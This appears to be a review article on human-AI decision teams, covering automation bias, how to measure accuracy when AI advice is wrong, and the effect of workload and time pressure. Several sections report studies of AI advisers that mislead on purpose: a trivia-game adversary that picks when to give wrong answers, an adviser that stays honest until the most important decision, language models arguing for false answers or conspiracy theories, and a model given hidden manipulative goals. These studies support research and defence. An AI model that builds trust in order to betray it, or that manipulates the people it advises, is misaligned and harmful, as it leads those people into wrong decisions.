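# Human-AI teams under high workload and misleading AI advice: how decision accuracy falls and what protects it

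## Decisions made with an AI adviser, and how their accuracy is measured

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an answer to a person, who makes the decision. Doctors use such systems to read scans and choose treatments, and armed forces are testing them for surveillance and targeting. In experiments, one or more people judge a case that has a right answer, with a recommendation from the AI, and researchers mark the final decision as right or wrong. The people and the AI adviser make up a human-AI team, even if there is only one person. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that psychologists had long studied a similar set-up without AI, in which a "judge" receives advice from another person and must decide what to do with it.

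An AI adviser usually helps, because its advice is usually right. Problems arise when the advice is wrong and the person has little time or attention to check it. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) describe a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain. She consults an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76 percent probability to a condition that fits the symptoms reasonably well, and she starts treating it. The patient actually has a different condition, for which that treatment is very risky. The doctor made the decision, but Holm and his co-authors suggest that overruling the system may have felt to her like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

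### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline-type cockpits and described pilots who used automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This habit leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice when other available information contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act on a problem because no advice came.

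*Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA from the late 1990s, measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. In a simulated flight task, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half of them also had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges never did. On average, those with the aid still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

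The unaided group matters in such a design because people also make mistakes on their own. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) made the same comparison in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for invented patients on a simulated hospital system, with a reliable drug reference a click away. Each scenario contained one harmful prescription. Students let the harmful drug through in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, and in 77.8% when the alert system was running but failed to flag the drug. They left out a particular safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts, and in 64.3% when a false alert warned against it. The difference between the two rates in each comparison, rather than the raw error rate, measures the effect of the bad advice.

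Both experiments used simple, scripted aids. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Unlike those aids, many AI advisers give a recommendation on every case, so people cannot mistake a missing alert for an all-clear, and the errors that researchers can observe are mostly commission errors. For example, an operator who agrees when an AI adviser labels a real target as harmless misses the target by following advice.

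### Why overall accuracy misleads

In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students who worked alone. Those totals alone would support installing the aid, but they don't show what happened at the events where it failed.

Overall accuracy, the share of all final decisions that are correct, remains the most common yardstick all the same. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found it in 16 of them. They object that it does not distinguish a person who recognised good advice from one who simply went along with it. The arithmetic behind the objection is short:

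overall accuracy = r × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Here r is the AI's reliability, the share of cases on which its advice is correct. Accuracy when the AI is wrong is the share of the remaining cases on which the final decision is correct. The formula is a weighted average, so when the AI is reliable, nearly all the weight falls on the first term, accuracy when the AI is right. Skitka's aid was right on 88 of 100 events, so r was 0.88. Her published averages imply that aided students responded correctly to 94.4% of those 88 events and 47.0% of the other 12 (own calculation). Weighted by 0.88 and 0.12, these figures give the overall accuracy of 88.67%, which looks high despite the errors students made when the aid was wrong.

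A recent experiment with simulated teams shows a wider gap between accuracy with correct and incorrect AI advice. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people viewed a virtual landscape from a drone and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets, while a coloured marker showed an AI's assessment of each object. The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. One of their methods for reaching a team decision was majority vote, with ties broken at random. In the darker, harder version of the task, eight-person majority votes were correct 99.00% of the time when the AI's assessment was right, 42.65% when it was wrong, and 89.35% overall.

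Those three percentages determine the remaining quantity in the formula:

r = (89.35 − 42.65) / (99.00 − 42.65) ≈ 0.83

The cue was therefore wrong on about 17% of trials (own calculation), and those trials produced about 92% of the teams' mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the teams usually were too. This is not apparent from their overall accuracy, which was about six percentage points higher than the 83% a person would have scored by always following the cue.

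An accuracy of 42.65% is below the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. People who learned nothing from the scene or the cue would be right about half the time, so a score well below chance requires some influence that pushes the team's members towards the wrong answer. An uninformed person can sometimes score above chance, however. In the drone task, 30 of every 50 objects were non-targets, so an operator who pressed "non-target" every time would have scored 60% over a whole block.

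The formula also shows how much a team's overall accuracy depends on its AI. If the drone teams kept the same accuracy on each kind of trial, their overall score would be 98.4% with a cue that was right 99% of the time and 70.8% with one that was right half the time (own calculation), although the people would be equally good in both cases.

Real people's behavior would probably not stay fixed like this. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving an AI adviser can therefore lower decision accuracy on the cases it still gets wrong, even as overall accuracy rises. This is another reason to report the two accuracies separately, because a test with a mediocre AI may be a poor guide to how the same people will handle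 the rare errors of a very good one.

### Agreeing, following and telling good advice from bad

Accuracy when the AI is wrong does not show how a mistake came about. An operator who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have abandoned a correct judgement, or may have misread the scene and reached that answer before seeing the advice. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the person thought before the advice arrived. Most now ask for a first answer, show the advice and then let people revise, a procedure Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of the 22 experiments they examined.

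If people answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can calculate the follow rate for wrong advice, which is how often people adopt incorrect advice that conflicts with their own judgement. They exclude cases where the person already agreed with the AI, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the remaining cases for tasks with two answers, in which either the person or the AI is right and the person either keeps or changes their answer. The switch fraction is a simpler measure that counts every change of mind towards the AI, whether the person gave up a correct answer or corrected a mistake.

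In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated these rates across ten earlier datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to detecting faked videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had begun with the right answer, people kept that answer in 80% of cases, so the follow rate for wrong advice was 20%. When the AI was right and the person had begun with the wrong answer, people adopted the advice in only 34% of cases. People were more prone to resisting correct advice than to being misled by wrong advice, and they rejected more good advice than bad.

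Follow rates from different papers are hard to compare without checking each rate's denominator. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, conflicts in which the AI was wrong made up only 13% of all cases, so a follow rate of 20% in those conflicts amounts to fewer than 3 reversals of a correct judgement per 100 decisions (own calculation). Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also measured how often people overturned correct first judgements after wrong AI advice. The rate was about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The difference between this 7% and the 20% does not show that pathologists are three times as resistant to wrong advice.

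Because their experts gave percentages rather than yes-or-no answers, Rosbach and colleagues also discuss a graded measure, the weight of advice. It is the distance a person's estimate moved, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight measures influence well, but a high value can mean good judgement or misplaced trust, depending on whether the AI was right.

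A follow rate cannot be calculated for the drone study because its operators saw the AI's colour as soon as the marker appeared over an object, so they gave no answer before seeing it. Some of the wrong votes that contributed to the 42.65% must have come from people who would have misjudged a dark scene even without the AI's advice.

People can become more willing to accept all advice, or they can become better at discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Either change can raise overall accuracy, but only better discrimination can raise accuracy both when the advice is correct and when it is incorrect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily greater willingness to accept advice can be mistaken for better discrimination. The researchers asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help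 from an AI adviser set to 75% reliability. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. Another also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the technical data separately, with an explanation for each conclusion and for the overall recommendation.

| | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with details and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
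| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display raised overall accuracy by about five points (bottom row), but the upper rows suggest that people had mainly become more willing to agree with the AI. Mishra and colleagues found that the shift was almost identical to what a uniform increase in agreement would produce, with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this and adopted the display. The loss on wrong advice is less certain than the gain on right advice, because only a quarter of the trials had wrong advice and the differences among the study's four groups on those trials could have arisen by chance. Both groups in the table did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 75%.

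Accuracy when the AI is wrong cannot be the only goal either, because simply removing the AI would raise it. In the prescribing experiment, that would have spared the students false alerts and false reassurance, but it would also have deprived them of the correct alerts. With those alerts, they let the harmful drug through in only 8.3% of scenarios, compared with 49.1% without them. At the reliability implied by the drone study, a safeguard that lowers accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right must raise it by almost five points when the AI is wrong to keep overall accuracy unchanged (own calculation). This calculation assumes that every mistake does equal harm, which is rarely true of missed tumours or misidentified targets, and a team might reasonably accept lower overall accuracy for protection against its gravest errors. An evaluation of any team design therefore needs to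 measure its effect on accuracy both when the AI is wrong and when it is right.

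## What makes advice misleading: error, built-in bias and intent

Misleading advice points to the wrong answer. The AI adviser may have made a mistake, it may have a built-in bias that makes it fail on certain cases, or someone may intend the advice to be wrong. A drone operator who sees a "target" marker over a harmless object cannot tell which cause is responsible. The cause still matters, because it affects which decisions go wrong and whether people can learn to expect the errors.

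### Four kinds of misleading advice

The simplest kind of misleading advice comes from random error, where the adviser is equally likely to be wrong on any case. People can learn how often such an adviser is wrong, but they can tell whether it is wrong on a particular case only by examining that case themselves.

Errors can also be concentrated on certain cases, such as images taken at night, so two advisers that are right equally often can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a cue in the drone task is right about 39 of 50 objects (78%), and 20 of the 50 are targets. An operator who always follows it will miss four or five targets if its 11 errors fall at random, but 11 if every error is a target marked as harmless (own calculation). However, errors that follow a pattern are easier to guard against. In the second case, the "target" markers are always right, so an operator who has noticed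 the pattern only needs to check the objects marked as harmless.

Bias may also come from the interests of whoever supplies the adviser. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) discusses a standard economic model in which the informed party always prefers a somewhat higher choice than the listener does, like a salesperson who wants the customer to spend a little more. In this model, the adviser still has some reason to be informative, but complete honesty is never in the adviser's interest.

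People can also plant errors on purpose. A researcher may choose in advance which cases the adviser will get wrong, to see what people do, or an attacker may tamper with a system to cause harm. Either way, the errors follow a fixed plan and do not depend on how people respond.

A strategic adviser, by contrast, times its wrong advice to do harm while staying trusted. It may give correct advice when people already know the answer and would notice a mistake, and wrong advice when they are unsure. Because its errors depend on the people it advises, its past accuracy can be a poor guide to what it will do next.

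Sobel's definitions help separate intent from effect. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false. Deception requires the speaker to have some idea of how the listener will interpret a message, and to send one that leaves the listener further from the truth than another would have. A message does damage if it leads the listener to make a worse decision than a different message would have. An honest AI adviser that makes a mistake can therefore do damage without lying or deceiving anyone. A strategic adviser needs some model of how people will react so that it can choose when to mislead them.

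Most experiments on AI "deception" measure the damage done by misleading advice. The 2025 drone study has the word in its title, but its misleading advice was a marker in the wrong colour, which did not change in response to the operators. Baker and colleagues told the operators that the colour was there to help, that the AI was not perfect and that they should make their own final judgement. A faulty sensor that produced the same wrong colours would have looked the same to the operators. The teams' below-chance accuracy when the colour was wrong is therefore evidence of the effect of wrong advice, but does not show what an adviser that chose when to mislead could do.

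### Honest mistakes, false reasons and late betrayal

Some advisers are harder to classify. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, programmed one version of the drone cue to be right 78% of the time, and again described its wrong colours as deceptive. An honest system could easily have the same accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, and can't tell good advice from bad, would do better to follow it every time. If people know how accurate the system is, it makes sense to call the wrong 22% of its advice misleading, but not the system itself. If its maker advertised 95% accuracy, that claim would mislead people about every piece of advice, including the correct ones.

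An adviser can also give the right answer for a false reason. For example, an AI might correctly identify a tumour but point to a harmless shadow as the evidence. This advice is not misleading in the sense used here, because a doctor who follows it makes the right decision, but the doctor may learn to look for shadows and misjudge a later patient. False reasons can also support wrong answers. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that persuasive explanations kept people's trust in incorrect advice close to their trust in correct advice.

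The most troubling case is an adviser that tells the truth until the most important decision. Suppose it is right on 99 minor decisions and wrong on the hundredth, which is worth as much as the other 99 together. Before the last decision, its record is identical to an honest adviser's. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but anyone who always follows it loses half of what was at stake (own calculation).

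Economists studied this problem long before there were AI advisers. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel modelled people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know and whose reliability they can judge only from conduct. That person benefits from building a reputation by supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analysed repeated advice in which one side controls how much is at stake. When the possible conflict of interest was large, the stakes rose over time. Starting with small decisions limits the harm from an early betrayal, but a good record on small decisions does not guarantee honesty on a large one.

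### An AI that could choose when to be wrong

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, put a strategic adviser into real teams. Seventy-five university students played a trivia game in 25 teams of three, and each team had an AI assistant. In each of the game's 25 rounds, the players first chose the question's difficulty, then answered it alone and stated their confidence. Next they saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. At the end of the round they learned the correct answer and their score.

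The score was the total points that the players had given to anyone with the correct answer. Suppose a player puts 60% of her points on the AI, 20% on herself and 10% on each teammate. If only the AI is right, 60% of her points count towards the score. If the AI is wrong and all three players are right, 40% count. The points therefore measured how much the players trusted each other and the AI, and misplaced trust lowered the team's score.

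For the first ten rounds, the researchers set the AI to answer honestly, with an accuracy of 75%. The players did not know that in the remaining 15 rounds it could give wrong answers to lower the team's score. Twelve teams faced a version of this adversary that predicted the players' trust with a formula from psychology, and 13 faced a version that predicted it from data about how other teams had behaved.

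Average scores fell below the level of the first ten rounds with both the formula-based and the data-based adversary. The drop with the formula-based adversary could have been chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about 12% of the time if the change in the AI had no effect (p = 0.12). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop with the data-based adversary (p < 0.01). Teams facing the data-based adversary also scored lower than teams facing the formula-based one (p < 0.05).

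Harder questions do not seem to explain the drop. In the rounds for which Musaffar and colleagues give a breakdown, teams chose hard questions 47% of the time before the switch and 49% afterwards. Average accuracy on the questions rose from about 42% before the switch to about 45% afterwards (own calculation).

It is less clear how much of the harm came from the timing of the errors, because an AI that was wrong more often might also have lowered the scores. To separate these effects, the study would have needed another group of teams whose AI made the same number of errors at random. The difference between the two adversaries suggests that the choice of errors matters, but one may also have been wrong more often than the other.

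The players became suspicious of the AI. The points they gave to its answer fell clearly over the 15 rounds with the data-based adversary (p < 0.001 for the downward trend), but only weakly with the formula-based one. The data-based adversary did more harm but also lost trust faster, so it only partly managed to do harm while staying trusted. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late, after the AI had done significant harm. The players also failed to learn which teammate deserved their points instead, and their trust in the best and worst players changed little.

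These players learned the right answer after every round, which is rare outside a game. A doctor may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was correct, so distrust might grow much more slowly. But this kind of adversary also needed to know who had been right, which is one reason Musaffar and colleagues expect it to be largely ineffective in real tasks.

Having another AI divide the points would not have solved the problem. The researchers gave several language models of the time the teams' answers, records and chat logs, and asked them to assign the points. All of them scored significantly lower in the adversarial rounds. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams over the whole game, but its score was among those that fell the most in those rounds.

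### How trust responds to successes and failures

The formula-based adversary used a trust model that Guo and Yang introduced in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). The model treats trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A person's trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve over that range whose shape depends on two quantities. One grows with every success that the person observes, and the other with every failure. In the version that Musaffar and colleagues used:

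trust ~ Beta(1 + w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub>, 1 + w<sub>f</sub>n<sub>f</sub>)

mean trust = (1 + w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub>) / (2 + w<sub>s</sub>n<sub>s</sub> + w<sub>f</sub>n<sub>f</sub>)

Here n<sub>s</sub> and n<sub>f</sub> are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>f</sub> are the weights the person gives to each. Someone who has seen nothing yet has a mean trust of 0.5. Musaffar and colleagues then scaled each player's trust in the AI and in the three players so that the values added up to 1.

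Suppose both weights are 1. After eight successes and two failures, mean trust is 9/12, or 0.75. Three further failures lower it to 9/15, or 0.60. If the person had instead seen 80 successes and 20 failures, the same three failures would lower mean trust only from 0.79 to 0.77 (own calculation). Later errors reduce trust less after a long record, which is why an adviser that intends harm might behave well for a long time first.

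Giving successes and failures equal weight is a simplification. Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated surveillance drones and reported their trust after each trial. For most of them, a failure weighed more than a success. If a failure counts twice as much, the person in the first example has a mean trust of 0.64 after ten cases, and three further failures lower it to 0.45 (own calculation).

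The model also ignores the order of successes and failures, so an error in the last round has the same effect as one in the first. It doesn't account for question difficulty either, although Musaffar and colleagues suspect that people lose more trust when an AI gets an easy question wrong. In their trivia game, the model predicted the division of points less accurately than assuming equal shares for everyone, including the AI. This may be one reason the adversary that relied on the model did less harm.

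### Language models that argue for false answers

Unlike a coloured marker, a language model can argue for its advice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for accuracy. The researchers paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for being convincing. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The researchers warned the quiz takers that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

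| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 points, almost twice as much as the human persuaders' did. Claude also raised accuracy more than they did when it argued for the right answer. In a follow-up with a partly different set of questions, the model DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when it argued for wrong answers. DeepSeek v3 was better than humans at misleading people, but not significantly better at persuading them of the truth.

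Claude's pull towards wrong answers weakened by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its pull towards right answers did not change significantly. This suggests that people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people far more chances to learn than an adviser that misled them once in 50 questions. The models in these experiments did not choose when to mislead, so their false answers were planted errors that they argued for skilfully.

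Both models date from 2024, and newer ones argue better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. These experiments tested persuasion in general rather than false answers, so they do not show how far a current model would lower quiz accuracy.

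The evidence on false beliefs is more direct. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. A correction straight afterwards brought belief below its starting level.

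Costello and colleagues then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theories, but raised belief by only 4.6 when it argued for them, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining increase illustrates Sobel's point that deception does not require lies. A model can lead people to a false conclusion by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and checking each statement separately would not reveal the problem.

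Among the newer models in the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers asked them to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards can evidently work, but people cannot assume their model has them. The experiments measured belief rather than decisions, so the numbers are not comparable with the quiz results.

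Manipulative tactics are not a reliable sign of harm either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations with 10,101 participants about public policy, finance and health, and sometimes also instructed it to use manipulative tactics. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Developers who count manipulative phrases in a model's output therefore still need to test how the model affects people's decisions.

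People's impressions of an AI agent offer little protection against manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary financial or emotional problems with either a neutral AI agent or one with a hidden aim. In the emotional scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the agent that had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. Teaching the agent established psychological tactics made little difference. In the same scenarios, 86.4% of people rated the manipulative agent without these tactics as helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral agent.

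## What workload is, and whether it makes people follow wrong advice more often

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's perception, attention and time, relative to that person's capacity, so a task that overwhelms a beginner may be easy for an expert. To reject misleading advice, people need another basis for an answer, such as a clear view of the scene, relevant knowledge or time to look things up. High workload can take these away.

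Experiments have not consistently shown that high workload makes people follow AI advice more readily, whether the advice is right or wrong, partly because researchers have produced workload in very different ways. Many researchers still expect this effect. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI systems that advise clinicians, treats it as established. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, lists time pressure among the things that can lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions.

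### Poor visibility, time pressure and competing tasks

One way to raise workload is to make the evidence harder to perceive. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, did this by dimming the light in a version of the drone task. Twenty-three people classified objects in daylight and in a dimmer scene, with half the ambient light and a lower sun, and had 2.5 seconds to respond to each object. In the dimmer scene, average accuracy fell from 93.84% to 77.55%, and average response time rose from 0.81 to 1.40 seconds. This version of the task had no AI advice, so the experiment did not test how people treat advice.

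Researchers can also keep the evidence clear but limit the time people have to examine it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. The faces then disappeared, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) instead put countdown timers on the screen while people solved logic puzzles. The timer for each puzzle turned red after 60 seconds, but people could keep working. Time pressure can lower accuracy even when no AI is involved. In *The PERFORM Study*, doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without time pressure and 49.6% with it.

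Workload can also come from having too many things to do, even when people have a clear view and plenty of time. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) used a simulation based on a NASA test, in which 72 students did four tasks at once: watching lights and gauges, tracking a target, handling communications and managing resources. Skitka's flight experiment also divided people's attention among several tasks.

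These kinds of workload overlap. The drone operators had the same 2.5 seconds in both scenes, so those who needed longer in dim light also had less time to spare. Difficulty is separate from these, since a decision can be hard even in good light, with no deadline and no other tasks. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies in which people often relied on AI appropriately in easy decisions but became much more overreliant in difficult ones. This may apply to poor visibility, which makes decisions harder, but it is weak evidence about deadlines or competing tasks.

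### How researchers measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people. Many researchers use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate such things as mental demand, effort and frustration. But ratings can miss workload that researchers have deliberately imposed. In a driving experiment, *When Context Dominates* (2026), some drivers also had to keep track of recent items in a memory task. On average, people rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with this task than without it, and rated their own performance higher.

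Response time is more objective, but some kinds of workload lengthen it and others shorten it, so a slow answer can indicate high workload in one experiment and low workload in another. Dim light slowed the drone operators, whereas the timers in the puzzle experiment cut the average time unaided people spent on each puzzle from 86 to 44 seconds.

Performance on a second task measures spare attention more directly. If people correct fewer gauges in time when the tracking task becomes harder, the tracking has probably taken attention from the gauges. This method works only if people keep the same priorities, because someone who decides the gauges don't matter will neglect them even with attention to spare.

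### The usual argument, step by step

The argument that workload makes people follow wrong advice runs as follows:

1. Checking advice takes attention.
2. Workload uses attention up.
3. People with a high workload therefore check less.
4. People follow wrong advice that they have not checked.

Checking AI advice takes attention, but the amount varies a great deal. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied on an AI less when checking its answer took less mental effort than solving the problem themselves. Even a busy person can probably check the advice if a glance at a gauge is enough. In other situations, checking is impossible. People in the face-matching experiment saw the system's answer only after the photographs had disappeared, so they had to rely on memory to judge it. If shorter viewing times made them more willing to follow the system,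 the reason must have been a weaker first impression rather than a skipped check.

The claim that workload uses up attention applies best to competing tasks. In poor light, people can still concentrate on the scene, but they can make out less in it. People can also respond to a harder task by making more effort, and the drone operators took longer over each object in dim light.

Whether people then check less depends partly on what they stand to lose. *Sidekick* (2026) asked people to do arithmetic while an AI agent filled in a spreadsheet and deliberately made two errors. Each correct sum earned one point, and the study set a 12-point penalty to encourage people to watch the agent. In pilot tests with the same competing task, people overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided using the agent when it was larger.

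People may also check less simply because they have an aid. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi analysed how medical students verified prescriptions and found that alerts reduced checking, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the alerts were wrong. Some evidence suggests that workload adds to this tendency. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less under higher time pressure.

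The last step fails if people ignore the advice. Reading a recommendation takes time, and someone with only a few seconds may stick with a first impression. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others in which people made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise that judgement. This protection against wrong advice should be strongest when the advice is long, and weaker for something like a coloured marker on a target, which takes almost no time to read. Checking the advice doesn't always prevent mistakes either. Lyell and colleagues note that some people in earlier studies followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information that contradicted it.

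The argument also leaves out that people's own judgement gets worse under high workload, which is a good reason to follow advice more. In daylight, the average drone operator was right 94% of the time without advice, and would lose a lot of accuracy by always following the cue, which was right 78% of the time. In dim light, the average operator was right about 78% of the time without advice, and would lose nothing by always following the cue (own calculation). Relying more on advice under high workload can therefore be sensible overall, even though it leads to more mistakes when the AI is wrong.

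### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affects professionals doing a familiar task. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other laboratory specialist, and just over half had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

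The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain kind of DNA test, as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assessments with the AI, participants moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, which is about 7% of all assessments.

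| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Time pressure increased people's reliance on the AI (p = 0.017) but did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. When they did abandon one, their final estimates were further from the truth under the time limit. In those cases, reliance was 0.65 with the limit and 0.58 without it, according to an earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Rosbach and her co-authors conclude that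 time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. The equal counts of 19 are out of all assessments, not out of the cases in which a correct judgement conflicted with wrong advice. People working alone made larger errors under the time limit, so there may have been fewer correct judgements to abandon. If so, 19 reversals under the time limit would mean that people followed wrong advice at a higher rate. The evidence for greater severity is also thin. It comes from two sets of 19 cases with widely scattered errors, and a difference of about eight points between them could easily arise by chance (own calculation).

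Some of the 38 reversals may not have been due to the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week might estimate 23% a fortnight later without any advice, which would count as a changed answer. To measure how often this happens, the experiment would have needed a group that repeated the task without the AI.

The evidence for the increase in reliance is stronger, although the measure, which resembles the weight of advice, ignores the direction of a change. Someone who moves from 40% to 30% after the AI suggests 60% has a weight of advice of −0.5 but scores 0.25 on this measure (own calculation). Hurried people may give less consistent estimates, which could raise the score without any extra influence from the AI. However, a separate analysis that accounted for direction also found greater reliance on the AI. Under the time limit, the weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer rose from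 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

In a companion paper on the same task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined what happened when the AI's estimate was close to a person's own mistaken one. People generally relied more on the AI when it supported their mistake, but this tendency was weaker under time pressure. Hurried experts may have relied on the AI more while paying less attention to whether it agreed with them.

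A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the time pressure of a busy laboratory. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many specimens to get through. They can normally spend longer on a difficult specimen and less on an easy one, but the experiment prevented this by timing each specimen separately.

### Other experiments on time pressure

The clearest evidence that time pressure makes people follow bad advice comes from the second puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 316 people. In each puzzle, participants applied a set of rules to choose a medicine for an imaginary alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle and was not the best medicine, people gave the same answer as the AI 41% of the time without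 a timer and 59% with one (p = 0.008).

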